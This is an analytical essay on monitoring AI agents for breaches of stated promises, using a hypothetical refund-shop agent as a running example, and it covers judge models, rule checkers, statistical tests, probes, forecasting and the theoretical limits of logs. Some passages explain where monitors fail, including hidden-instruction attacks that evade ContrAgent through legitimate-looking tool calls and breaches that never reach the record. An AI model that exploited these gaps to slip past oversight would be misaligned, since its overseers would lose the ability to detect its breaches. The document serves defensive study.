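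PolicyGuard-4B reportedly outperformed larger general models while running much faster. Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, exceeded 88% accuracy and took 0.2 to 0.36 seconds per pair. DeepSeek V3.1 reached 86.1%, and its scores imply a recall of about 86% and a false-alarm rate of about 14% if violations are as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark. General models with 3 to 8 billion parameters reached 61% to 69% accuracy, compared with about 58% for always answering "no violation".

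Most of the judges in these experiments are old models, but a newer model can also miss breaches. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a third of them in the June 2026 test by Li and colleagues.

### Repeated runs, long traces and exceptions

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can judge the same trace differently if asked twice. Xiao and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer fixed rules, citing work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) on safety judgements. Sharma and colleagues ran their judge with a randomness setting of 1.0 and scored each trace once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary if they were repeated.

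Wen and colleagues turned off the model's randomness, which makes its verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. Their rubric still leaves room for variation. It assigns 50 to 70 points for "a few" moderate violations and 30 to 60 for two or three violations, scaled by severity. A trace with two moderate violations fits both ranges, so its score could fall on either side of the threshold of 65.

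A team can measure how consistently a language model judges breaches by having it judge 100 traces five times each and counting the traces that receive mixed verdicts. A majority vote improves accuracy if the errors are independent. For example, if three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict would be right about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help when all the judges misread the rule in the same way.

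A guard that checks each call separately is more likely to wrongly flag a long trace than a short one. The *AgentPolicyForge* guard works this way, flagging a trace if it confirms any suspected breach. Its test used 114 traces from the VIOLA dataset, with about 15 calls per trace. If such a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless calls, with each error independent of the others, it would flag 14% of harmless traces with 15 calls and 39% of those with 50. Judging the whole trace at once avoids this accumulation, but the judge then has to find a single sentence in the entire trace. PolicyGuard's benchmark is a weak test of that difficulty because its runs average only 9.3 actions.

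How ambiguous cases are labelled can change which judge looks better. Luo and colleagues labelled the ambiguous cases among 1,476 records twice, once strictly and once leniently, and tested models without AgentAuditor's help against both sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the higher F1 score against the strict labels, with 87.3% to GPT-4.1's 78.8%. GPT-4.1 scored higher against the lenient labels, with 86.9% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 74.9%. A company that chose its judge from only one of these tests would have adopted that test's standard for ambiguous cases without noticing.

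### Judging a model from the same family

A judge might also be lenient towards models from its own developer. In the AgentPex study, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave average scores of 62.6 and 62.9 to the two OpenAI agents and 57.6 to Claude, although Claude completed slightly more tasks. Leniency could explain the gap, but so could Claude's behaviour. It wrote to the customer while calling a tool far more often than the others, which is a real violation that anyone can count. The scores alone don't show whether leniency played a part.

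A better test would have judges from several developers score the same traces, with people labelling a sample. If each judge missed more breaches by models from its own family than the other judges did, leniency would be the likely cause. Li and colleagues used a Claude judge on runs that partly came from another Claude model, but had no judge from another family for comparison. Hua and colleagues avoided the issue by labelling runs for their insurance scheme with three models, none from the developers of the GLM and Qwen models that ran the agents.

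### When the labels are in dispute

On ClawsBench, the majority of Hua and colleagues' three labelling models agreed with two people on 24 of 30 runs but found only one of the people's five breaches. These figures determine the rest of the comparison:

| | Models: breach | Models: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: breach | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| People: no breach | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 3 | 27 | 30 |

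Someone who answered "no breach" every time would have matched the people on 25 runs, one more than the models did. Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.800 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) = 0.14.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before they discussed their differences, the two people had agreed on 27 of the 30 runs (κ = 0.52), so even they applied the rules slightly differently.

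Suppose a monitor flags exactly the five runs in which the people found a breach. It is perfect when measured against the people's labels, but against the models' labels for the same traces, it detects one of three breaches, a recall of 33%, and raises four false alarms.

The 27 matches out of 30 on τ³-bench are also less reassuring than they sound, because the models found a breach in 84% of all runs there. If those 30 runs were typical, answering "breach" every time would have matched on about 25 of them.

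PolicyGuard's labels are more reliable on this measure. When people labelled 287 pairs again, they agreed with the original labels in 89.8% of cases. If one label in ten is wrong, a judge that matches 90% of the labels could be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time, depending on how many of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. A difference of two percentage points between judges is therefore weak evidence that one is better. PolicyGuard-4B was also trained on labels produced in the same way as its test labels, so copying the labelling model's systematic mistakes would have raised its score.

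In promise theory, a promise is broken only if it was broken from every reasonable point of view. By that standard, a disputed run is not a breach, and a study could report recall for the undisputed breaches alone. That figure would be easier to defend but would exclude the hardest cases, so I would want the study to also report the share of disputed runs and the recall under a strict and a lenient reading. For a public promise such as P6, the shop can reduce disagreement by publishing its rubric and examples before the agent starts work.

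### Combining a checker with a judge

Sharma and colleagues recommend sending each rule to the mechanism that suits it. At the refund shop, a checker would decide P1, P2 and P3, and a judge would decide P6. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that on τ³-bench the judge would still have to deal with the 81 missed runs that depended on where the agent's statements came from, and another 17 that depended on whether the agent could handle a request.

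The shop might also ask the judge to review the checker's alerts, which would help where a rule is too literal. In one ClawsBench run, the agent had to verify its target before a destructive action. It read the member counts and recent messages of two small channels before archiving them, but the fixed rule raised a false alarm because it accepted only one particular query as verification.

Such a review can also discard correct alerts. If the judge from Li and colleagues' study reviewed VIGIL's 19 correct and 98 false alerts in the example of 1,000 refund sessions, and its errors were independent of VIGIL's, about 13 correct alerts and 6 false ones would remain. The list would be manageable, but the shop would lose about a third of the breaches VIGIL had found. For objective promises, correcting the rule is the better remedy.

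The judge costs little to run. AgentPex needs about nine model calls per trace, which together take 139 seconds and cost about two US cents at GPT-5 mini's prices. Judging all 1,000 sessions would cost $19, and a judge that checked only P6 would need fewer calls. A checker as fast as ContrAgent adds almost nothing to the cost.

With the same 6% false-alarm rate as Li and colleagues' judge, a language model would wrongly flag about 61 of the 980 sessions without a breach. A person spending five minutes on each would need about five hours to review them.

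## Detecting breaches that show only across many runs or before they occur

P5 is the promise that the refund agent will answer at least 95% of requests within an hour. One late answer doesn't break it, so a monitor that examines sessions one at a time can't find a breach. The shop has to calculate the percentage across sessions, and it must first choose a period to measure because P5 doesn't include one.

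If the period is a calendar month, counting the late answers is enough for the final verdict. Out of 1,000 requests, at most 50 can be late. An agent with an underlying late rate of 4% would still exceed that limit by chance in about one month in twenty. Statistics help to judge, while the month is still running, whether the underlying rate has risen above 5%.

### A sequential test for P5

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, updates a score after every request. The shop picks two late rates to tell apart, here 5% (promise just kept) and 10% (clearly broken), and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. Each outcome changes the score by the logarithm of its probability at 10% divided by its probability at 5%:

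- late answer: ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693
- punctual answer: ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054

The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. At −2.94, the test ends in favour of 5%.

If the true rate is 10%, the score rises by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per request. About 95% of tests end at 2.94 and the rest at −2.94, so the average final score is 2.65. Detection therefore takes about 2.65/0.0207 = 128 requests on average. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 290 requests for the same error rates.

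The test is weak when the true late rate lies between the two rates it compares. At 7.2%, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the alarm sounds only about half the time, although the agent is missing its target. The shop could test 5% against 6% instead, but it would then need about 2,700 requests on average to detect a rate of 6%.

A shop that monitors P5 permanently has to restart the test after each all-clear, and each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. At a steady late rate of 5%, the shop would get a false alarm about every 3,200 requests. Removing the lower limit avoids the restarts. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a test of this kind, based on betting, for systems of several agents. In the refund example, the shop would start with a stake of 1, double it after every late answer and multiply it by 0.947 after every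 punctual one, which is Wald's score without the logarithm. If the chance of a late answer, given everything that came before, never exceeds 5%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. However, the test reacts slowly after a long period of compliance. After 1,000 requests at a late rate of 5%, the score averages about −17, and if the rate then doubled, the alarm would take about 950 more requests.

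An outage can trigger either version. Five late answers in a row add 3.47 to the score, even if fewer than 5% of the whole month's answers are late. The shop's engineers would want that alert, but it doesn't establish a breach of P5.

### What a clean sample proves

A single unapproved refund breaks P1, so the shop may want evidence that such breaches are rare. If each run independently has a 1% chance of containing a breach, the probability that n runs contain none is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 clean runs exclude a breach rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but they don't show that the rate is zero. Excluding a rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 clean runs. If one run in the sample contains a breach, excluding a rate of 1% or more takes 473 runs.

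These figures also assume that the monitor detects every breach. ContrAgent's recall on stored SOPBench traces was about 75%. At 75% recall, a breach rate of 1% produces alerts in only 0.75% of runs, so the shop needs 398 runs without an alert. The runs must also resemble the ones the shop cares about. Hundreds of undisputed $20 refunds are poor evidence of what the agent does when an angry customer demands $150, and old runs become much less informative when the agent switches to a new model version.

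### Contracts with a stated probability

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, writes the tolerance for failure into the promise. A contract lists preconditions, invariants (rules that hold throughout a session), governance policies such as spending limits, and recovery actions. It separates hard rules, for which any violation is a breach, from soft rules, which the agent may break briefly. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" the contract if, given the preconditions,

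- with probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the session;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the shop makes P1 and P2 hard rules, adds ten soft rules about tone and layout, and chooses p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent could break P1 in one session out of a hundred and still satisfy the contract. It could also break one soft rule permanently, since following nine out of ten meets the 90% requirement. If it broke two at once, it would have three steps to correct one of them. Customers who read only "the agent obtains approval before every refund" would expect approval every time, so the shop would have to publish p as well.

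Bhardwaj tested the framework on his own benchmark of 200 scenarios, with 1,980 sessions across seven models. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and a rate of 88% would fail a contract with p = 0.99. Agents with a contract detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without one missed. This difference is weak evidence of accuracy, because an agent without a contract has no rules to check itself against.

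Testing whether an agent reaches p again requires a large enough sample. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework, passes an agent only if the lower confidence limit of its pass rate is at least p. For p = 0.99 and 95% confidence, an agent with no failures needs at least 299 sessions to pass. *AgentAssay* defines δ and k differently, however, with δ as the limit on a measure of drift and k as a number of consecutive observations. A provider that advertises a (p, δ, k) contract therefore has to say which definition it uses.

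Probabilities are harder to combine when several agents work together. If two agents each fail on 5% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25%. Bhardwaj's first paper assumed independence when combining the reliabilities of agents in a chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues later tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another, using fixed scoring rules. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. With that overlap, two agents that each fail on 5% of tasks would both fail on 4.7%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor had no clear further effect.

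### Baselines of normal behaviour

A monitor can also look for changes in behaviour without deciding whether any particular action broke a rule. It first records a baseline, meaning what the agent normally does, and then measures how far recent actions depart from it. Bhardwaj's drift score is

D = 0.6 × (share of rules not satisfied, by weight) + 0.4 × JSD(P ‖ Q)

where P is the mix of recent actions, Q is the mix in a reference session that complied with the rules, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between 0 (same mix) and 1 (no action in common). With M as the average of the two mixes,

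JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

Suppose approvals, refunds and confirmations each make up a third of the refund agent's calls in the reference session. Three possible changes give these values:

| Change in behaviour | JSD | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops requesting approval | 0.19 | P1, at every refund |
| Half of all calls go to a new parcel-tracking tool | 0.31 | None |
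| The agent pays first and requests approval afterwards | 0 | P1, at every refund |

The harmless change has the highest value. The reversed order has a value of zero because the measure counts actions and ignores their sequence. A baseline of pairs of consecutive actions would detect the reversal, but it would also flag the new tool.

A habitual breach is harder to find this way. On τ²-bench, for example, Claude 3.7 habitually writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same turn. A baseline learned from its successful runs would treat the breach as normal and might flag the few runs that obeyed the rule. Bhardwaj avoids this by requiring a compliant reference session, but somebody must first check that session against the rules. Google's patent *Probabilistic Governance and Telemetry Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) instead defines the permitted region of behaviour in advance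 and measures the agent's "drift velocity" within it. For the refund shop, a departure from the baseline is a good reason to check more traces, but only those checks can establish a breach.

### Probing the agent with test requests

Some breaches occur only after unusual requests, which customers may not make for months. A tester can send such requests deliberately. Red Hat and Microsoft have both published accounts of their own tools for this, but these are not independent evaluations.

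Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, which tests whether an agent stays within its "agent card", a public declaration of its abilities that other agents use when they delegate work. For an agent that declares it can look up current weather, AgentTrust generates three kinds of requests:

- in scope, such as the weather in Paris;
- out of scope, such as scheduling a meeting;
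- near misses, such as how much snow Boston got last winter.

AgentTrust uses a language model to score each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, then looks up which tools the agent called. The tools the agent used for in-scope requests form a baseline, and a language model checks whether each one fits a declared ability. If the agent uses a declared tool for an out-of-scope request, AgentTrust halves the score for that reply. If the agent calls an undeclared tool even once, its trust score for the whole test drops to zero.

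Some breaches appear in the record of an agent's tool calls but not in its replies. An agent may answer "I can only help with weather-related queries" after calling a tool it never declared. Another agent, asked about the weather in Tokyo, may describe the general climate without calling a tool. AgentTrust treats that as a breach because the agent's card implies live data.

Red Hat reports that violations cluster at the near misses but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Some near misses may also be disputes about wording. For example, Red Hat mentions the UV index as a topic close to weather, but a reasonable reader could count it among "current weather conditions". AgentTrust handles only single exchanges so far, and its baseline is less reliable for agents with dozens of tools, because the test requests may never trigger tools that are used rarely but legitimately.

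Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes ASSERT, which generates tests from a written requirement. Its example is a demonstration bank-support agent that must verify authorisation before reading or changing sensitive records. ASSERT varied the type of record, the request and the pressure from the user, ran the agent and recorded every tool call. The tests showed that the authorisation check worked for deposit accounts, but nobody had connected it to the loan, brokerage and client-record services added later.

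The agent broke the requirement on 8% of 72 fixed test prompts. A stricter prompt reduced this to 6%, and a fixed rule covering all the services reduced it to 0%. None of the three versions wrongly refused a permitted request. Even if all 72 prompts could have triggered a breach, zero breaches would rule out only breach rates above about 4%. The stronger reason to trust the fixed rule is that anyone can read it and confirm that it covers every service.

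A second test used 120 new cases about users who claimed authority they could not prove. Here no recorded field separated the coercive requests from the legitimate ones, so Microsoft compared a stricter prompt with a trained classifier. Both eliminated the observed breaches. With the classifier, the agent mishandled 27% of legitimate requests, the same as with no new control, but with the stricter prompt it mishandled 47%. Microsoft cautions that these synthetic cases don't show how common such failures are in real use.

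### Forecasting a breach

If a monitor predicts that the agent will not send the confirmation for order 18, it can prompt the agent to send it while P3 is still pending. The monitor should label this alert a forecast, since the agent has not yet broken the promise.

Pereira and colleagues forecast breaches from the agent's plan. Their method estimates the remaining distance to the promised result after each action and identifies landmarks, which are intermediate states that every successful plan must pass through. An action counts as unhelpful if it increases the distance and doesn't lead towards a nearby landmark. The method treats the promise as abandoned if too large a share of actions are unhelpful or if the promised result has become unreachable.

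In one example, a plane has to deliver two boxes and makes a pointless return flight. Two of its nine actions are unhelpful, which is within a tolerance of 30%. But if the creditor applied the same formula after every action, the return flight would set off an alert, because two of the first five actions would be unhelpful. The alert would lapse two actions later. An early warning can therefore be premature even when the method identifies every unhelpful action correctly.

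In a test of 30 problems, Pereira and colleagues report detecting abandonment in nearly all cases. They also measured how well the method finds individual unhelpful actions in eight simulated domains. In two of them, the best way of estimating distance gave perfect precision and recall, but in a satellite domain, recall never exceeded 53%. The method also needs a formal model of every action's conditions and effects. Such a model is available for a planning puzzle, but a refund shop would have to write one.

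*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plan with statistics from earlier runs. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. From these frequencies, it calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. For P3, suppose that while a confirmation is outstanding, the next event is the confirmation in 50% of cases, the close in 20% and something else in 30%. If other events leave these chances unchanged, the probability that the agent confirms before the close is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would intervene.

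In seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a violation, ProbGuard gave a warning every time. At a threshold of 0.3, the average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario, with no false alarms on separate safe runs. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, the setting that produced the longest warning, 38.66 seconds. The driving software was not a language-model agent.

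The ProbGuard researchers did use one, GPT-4o mini, for simulated household tasks. When ProbGuard stopped a run as soon as it predicted danger, the results were:

| Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, completed tasks fell by 82%, which suggests that ProbGuard stopped about four in five of the runs that would have ended well. Warning the agent instead of stopping it worked better at that threshold. With warnings, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 runs, although its analysis requires at least 530 for a formal guarantee in the household setting.

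TRAC, the system by Alamdari and colleagues, needs no earlier runs. It has the agent's model generate several possible continuations, three steps long in the experiments, and checks each against the temporal formulas. It estimates the risk of a violation as the share of continuations that break a formula. If the risk is too high, TRAC can generate new replies and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the agent of the unmet part of the rule, or take the next action from a model instructed only to comply. In three text-based environments, with 40 runs per method, at least one of these interventions reduced violations for every model tested, without a significant loss in task performance.

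Alamdari and colleagues measured violations and task performance, but not how many interventions were unnecessary. Warnings come at most three steps ahead, and a small sample can miss a real risk. If 10% of continuations lead to a breach, ten samples will contain no breach 35% of the time. The sampling also assumes that the agent receives no new input after the first step, so in a refund session it would not account for the customer changing the subject before the agent has sent the confirmation.

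## What a monitor can and cannot decide from the record

A verdict, unlike a forecast, concerns what the agent has already done. Even so, a monitor sometimes cannot reach a verdict, however good its checker or judge is. For some types of promise, the record of a single session is never enough. In other cases, the record looks the same whether the agent kept the promise or broke it.

### "Never" and "eventually"

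Computer scientists distinguish two types of requirement for a single run of a program. A safety property forbids something bad, such as a refund above $100 (P2). A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined liveness and showed that every property of a run is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

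The bad thing in a safety property has to meet two conditions, which Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, summarise. A monitor must be able to observe it in finite time, and no later event may remedy it. In formal terms, S is a safety property if

every run outside S has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into S.

For P2, that beginning ends with the first refund above $100. The agent may recover the money a minute later, but the trace still contains the forbidden refund. L is a liveness property if

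every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in L.

Nothing a monitor has observed so far can therefore refute a liveness property.

Suppose the shop promises to delete a customer's data at some point after the customer asks. A recorded deletion confirms the promise for that customer, but until then nothing can refute it, because the shop could still delete the data later. A single refund that is too large refutes P2, but a monitor cannot confirm P2 while the agent is still working, because the next refund might be too large. If the deletion promise covers all future customers, a monitor can neither confirm nor refute it as long as new requests can arrive.

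Adding a deadline to an open-ended promise lets a monitor detect when it is broken. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of access to a shared resource. The requirement that nobody waits forever is not a safety property, but it becomes one if the wait is limited to a fixed number of seconds. If the shop promises deletion within 30 days, a monitor can report a breach on day 31.

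P3 (a confirmation of every refund before the close) combines a safety part and a liveness part, in the way Alpern and Schneider describe. The safety part is that the agent does not close the session while it owes a confirmation, and the liveness part is that the confirmation eventually arrives. An agent that neither sends the message nor closes the session never breaks the safety part, so the verdict stays pending forever. Schneider points out the same loophole in a rule that an online seller, once paid, may do nothing except provide the service. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing complies with that rule. The shop can close the loophole in P3 by limiting how long a session may last.

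### Detecting a breach that nobody could have blocked

Schneider also proved that a mechanism that only watches a run and stops it before a violation can enforce nothing but safety properties. This is because it evaluates each run by itself, has no information about the future and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Even some safety properties cannot be enforced this way. If P3 required a confirmation within ten minutes, stopping the agent after nine minutes without one would guarantee a breach, because the deadline would still pass. If the limit were ten actions instead, the monitor could stop the agent before it used them up. The agent would not have broken the promise as worded, but the customer would still have no confirmation.

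*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. An audit only needs to observe, so a monitor can report a missed deadline that it could not have prevented.

### Promises that compare sessions

Suppose the shop makes a seventh promise, P7, that its agent treats like requests alike. It publishes the facts that count, namely the type of item, the price, the days since delivery and the reason for the return. One customer asks for a refund on a $40 lamp that arrived broken three days ago, and the agent refuses. Nothing in that session breaks P7. The breach appears only beside another session in which the agent granted a refund on the same facts. As a formula, P7 requires that for all sessions s and s′

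facts(s) = facts(s′) → decision(s) = decision(s′).

An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on which other runs are possible.

One program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with nothing fixing which of the three it chooses, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit and so reveals it. Both programs can produce a run in which the secret is 1 and the output is 1, so a record of that run cannot show which program produced it.

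P7 is one of the easier hyperproperties to monitor, because two conflicting sessions are enough to prove a violation and no other session can remove the conflict. For some promises, proving a violation takes more than two sessions. Suppose the shop promises that its agent will never reveal a customer's full card number, even across several conversations. If the agent reveals a different four of the sixteen digits in each of four sessions, only the four records together prove the breach, so a monitor that discards its data after each session would miss it.

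Clarkson and Schneider prove that if at most k runs are enough to refute a requirement, it can be restated as an ordinary safety property of k runs placed side by side. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) describes monitors that watch a fixed set of runs in this way, and reports that they can cover every hyperproperty that a finite set of observations can permanently refute. Checking P7 is manageable because, although a thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs, a program can group the sessions by the four published facts and compare decisions only within each group.

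A record without conflicts does not prove that the agent keeps P7, since a pair of customers who would reveal a conflict may not have turned up yet. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may also refuse one customer and refund the next without any bias, though this still breaks P7 as worded. If the shop had promised only that like customers have the same chance of a refund, two sessions would not be enough to check the promise, and the shop would need a statistical test over many.

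### Promises that a log of sessions can never refute

Whether a promise was kept can depend on runs that never took place. Suppose the shop's staff keep private notes on customers, and the shop promises that these notes never influence a decision. This promise is a form of noninterference, a classic requirement that Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982 and that Clarkson and Schneider discuss. It requires that for every run with secret inputs, the system could also produce a run without them that looks the same to ordinary users. If the log contains no matching run, the system may be unable to produce one, or nobody may have made the necessary request yet, so the log alone cannot establish a breach.

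A tester can supply the missing run by repeating a stored session with the notes removed and everything else unchanged. If the tester has switched off the model's randomness and the decision changes, the notes influenced it. A similar test covers part of P4 (customer data only for that customer's request). The tester changes one customer's data and repeats another customer's session. If the reply changes, the agent used the first customer's data for the second customer's request. Both tests require a harness that can reproduce the original tool results, and neither can detect uses of the data outside the repeated session.

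P5 (at least 95% of requests answered within an hour) has a related problem if it names no period, because later punctual answers could always bring the percentage back up. If 100 of the first 1,000 answers are late, the agent is at 90%, but another 1,000 punctual answers would bring it to exactly 95%. Clarkson and Schneider, who note that service agreements usually include such percentages, show that no finite set of observations can refute a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because enough quick responses could still bring the mean down. Measuring P5 by calendar month removes the problem. The shop could also promise to answer every request within an hour, which a single late answer would refute, but that is a much stricter promise.

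### When different actions look the same

The discussion so far assumes that the monitor has an accurate record of every action, but real monitors often do not. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) and Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) studied what a monitor of norms in a multi-agent system can conclude when it cannot tell two different actions apart.

The monitor checks the rule against every run that could have produced the record. The verdict is "broken" if all of those runs break the rule, "kept" if all of them keep it, and "undecidable" if some break it and others don't. The missing fields that *Auditable Agents* describes are one cause of undecidable verdicts.

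Suppose the refund agent can also grant store credit, which needs no approval, and the log records refunds and credits alike as "payout". The log contains an approval for order 17, a payout of $60 on order 17 and a payout of $40 on order 18. These entries lead to different verdicts:

- The agent kept P1 (approval before every refund) for order 17, whichever type of payout it was.
- The agent kept P2 for both orders, because neither amount exceeds $100.
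- P1 is undecidable for order 18, because the agent broke it if the payout was a refund and kept it if the payout was a credit.

More information can settle the open case. If the payment system never grants more than $25 in store credit, the $40 must have been a refund, and the agent broke P1. A bank statement showing a $40 card payment to the customer of order 18 would lead to the same conclusion, but only when combined with the log, because the statement doesn't contain approvals.

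If there is no further evidence, the shop can replace P1 with a rule that the monitor can decide. Suppose 40 payouts in a month had no approval, 10 of them were refunds, and 4 of those refunds exceeded $25. Flagging every unapproved payout finds all 10 breaches but raises 30 false alarms. Flagging only those above $25 raises no false alarms but finds 4 of the 10 breaches. The broad rule suits a shop that can review 40 cases by hand, and the narrow one suits a shop that wants to penalize without a review.

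Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent leaks of secret information also enforce a stricter rule than the intended one. One of his example rules forbids sending any message after reading a file. Such a rule would prevent some of the refund agent's breaches of P4, but it would also stop the agent from reading an order and then sending the confirmation that P3 requires.

On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, agents under ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' rule checker, scored 100% on safety in six of the seven areas and 83% in the university area. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to an agent that made a permitted change, which the benchmark could not distinguish from a forbidden one because it scores only the outcome. A harmless run can therefore look like a breach when it is judged by outcome alone.

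The second case comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, where ContrAgent looks for calls with suspicious targets. In 18% of the attacks ContrAgent missed, the hidden text led the agent to make a call whose arguments were all legitimate values. An honest request could have produced the same call, so no rule about where the values came from would have flagged it.

### Effects that never reach the record

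Of the missed attacks, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a better rule about tool calls could have caught at most the remaining 18%. To detect the other 82%, a monitor would have to read the agent's messages or notice that the agent had abandoned the user's task.

Another example is the breach inside the script secure_archive.py, which VIGIL, the solver-based checker, missed. Li and colleagues report that the script contained a command to set a password for the archive, but the command had no effect. Nothing in the script's name or the call that started it showed that the command would fail to set a password.

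VIGIL treats its record as complete, so it marks a ban on network access as kept if the trace contains no network call, even if a script opened a connection. "Undecidable" would be more accurate for any run that includes an unexamined script. But coding agents run scripts constantly, so an auditor who returned "undecidable" each time would rarely decide whether a promise was kept.

Recording more is the better solution. Li and colleagues suggest instrumenting the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs, more deeply. An operating-system-level recorder could log that the script wrote one file and deleted another. It might not show whether the archive was encrypted, so the shop would also have to inspect the file.

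Schneider pointed out in 2000 that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with command-line access can send data in so many ways that the shop cannot be sure it has listed them all. Giving the agent fewer tools therefore makes a verdict of "kept" more credible.

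### What the data was for

P4 would be hard to check even with a perfect record, because it concerns a purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) distinguishes "only for" policies, which allow data to be used only for listed purposes, from "not for" policies, which forbid a particular purpose. P4 is an "only for" promise, while Yahoo's statement that it did not use the content of stored emails for marketing was a "not for" promise.

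They define an action as being for a purpose if the agent chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to his own private practice for a special test. He says he wanted a diagnosis, but he also stood to profit. The auditor can observe only his actions, not his plan, and therefore asks whether any good plan for reaching a diagnosis would include sending the record.

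The answer depends on the circumstances:

- If he sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice had nothing to test, so the transfer could not have been for treatment.
- If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, the transfer was redundant, because he could have reached the diagnosis without it.
- If he needed a specialist and two were equally good, sending the record to either one was for treatment, even though neither was strictly necessary.
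- If the test was his best option but failed, the transfer was still for treatment.

To automate this reasoning, the auditor builds a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probable results of each action in each situation and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. An optimal plan has the highest expected total score. Suppose an outside laboratory has an 80% chance of reaching a diagnosis, the physician's practice has a 50% chance, and the two are otherwise equal. Then no optimal plan uses the practice, so the auditor concludes that the transfer was not for treatment. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant actions, even those that leave the total score unchanged.

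An auditor's verdict on P4 depends on its model of the task as well as on the log. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp, and the agent retrieves the order, the delivery date and five years of purchases. If the shop's refund rules depend only on the order and the delivery date, the purchase history could not change the decision, so retrieving it did not serve the request and the agent broke P4. The same query would be legitimate if the rules included a check for customers who return goods unusually often.

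A log that fits the stated purpose proves much less. The agent needs the customer's email address to send the confirmation, but it might also add the address to a marketing list through an unrecorded channel. As Tschantz and colleagues note, the same actions can serve different purposes, so an auditor can never be sure which purpose the agent had. The agent may mention a purpose in its written reasoning, but that account may be incomplete or wrong.

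If the shop makes a "not for" promise, such as not to use data for marketing, a query that could not have helped with marketing keeps the promise. If a query could have served both marketing and the refund, the monitor cannot tell from the log whether it broke the promise. In many cases, then, a log can show that an agent broke an "only for" promise, but with a "not for" promise it can show only that the agent complied.

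The method also assumes that the audited party plans rationally. Language-model agents sometimes make useless queries by mistake, and the method would treat such a query as evidence of another purpose. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge further difficulties when someone pursues several purposes at once. A shop that uses this method has good reason to investigate an unexplained query, but it should rule out a simple mistake before it accuses anyone of misusing data.

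### Verdicts by type of promise

For each type of promise, the table below lists the record a monitor needs, the earliest time it can reach a verdict, and the errors that remain possible. "Close" means the end of the session.

| Type of promise | Record needed | When a verdict is possible | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never do something (P2) | Every refund and its amount | Broken: at the first large refund. Kept: at the close | Misses refunds outside the record |
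| Do one thing before another (P1) | Every refund and approval, with order numbers | Broken: at the unapproved refund. Kept: at the close | Misses unrecorded refunds; a lost approval causes a false alarm |
| Do something by a deadline (P3) | Refunds, confirmations and the close, or a clock | Broken: at the deadline. Kept: at the close, if no confirmation is outstanding | A confirmation outside the record causes a false alarm |
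| Do something eventually, with no deadline | The promised action | Kept: when it happens. Broken: never while it is still possible | Endless delay goes unreported |
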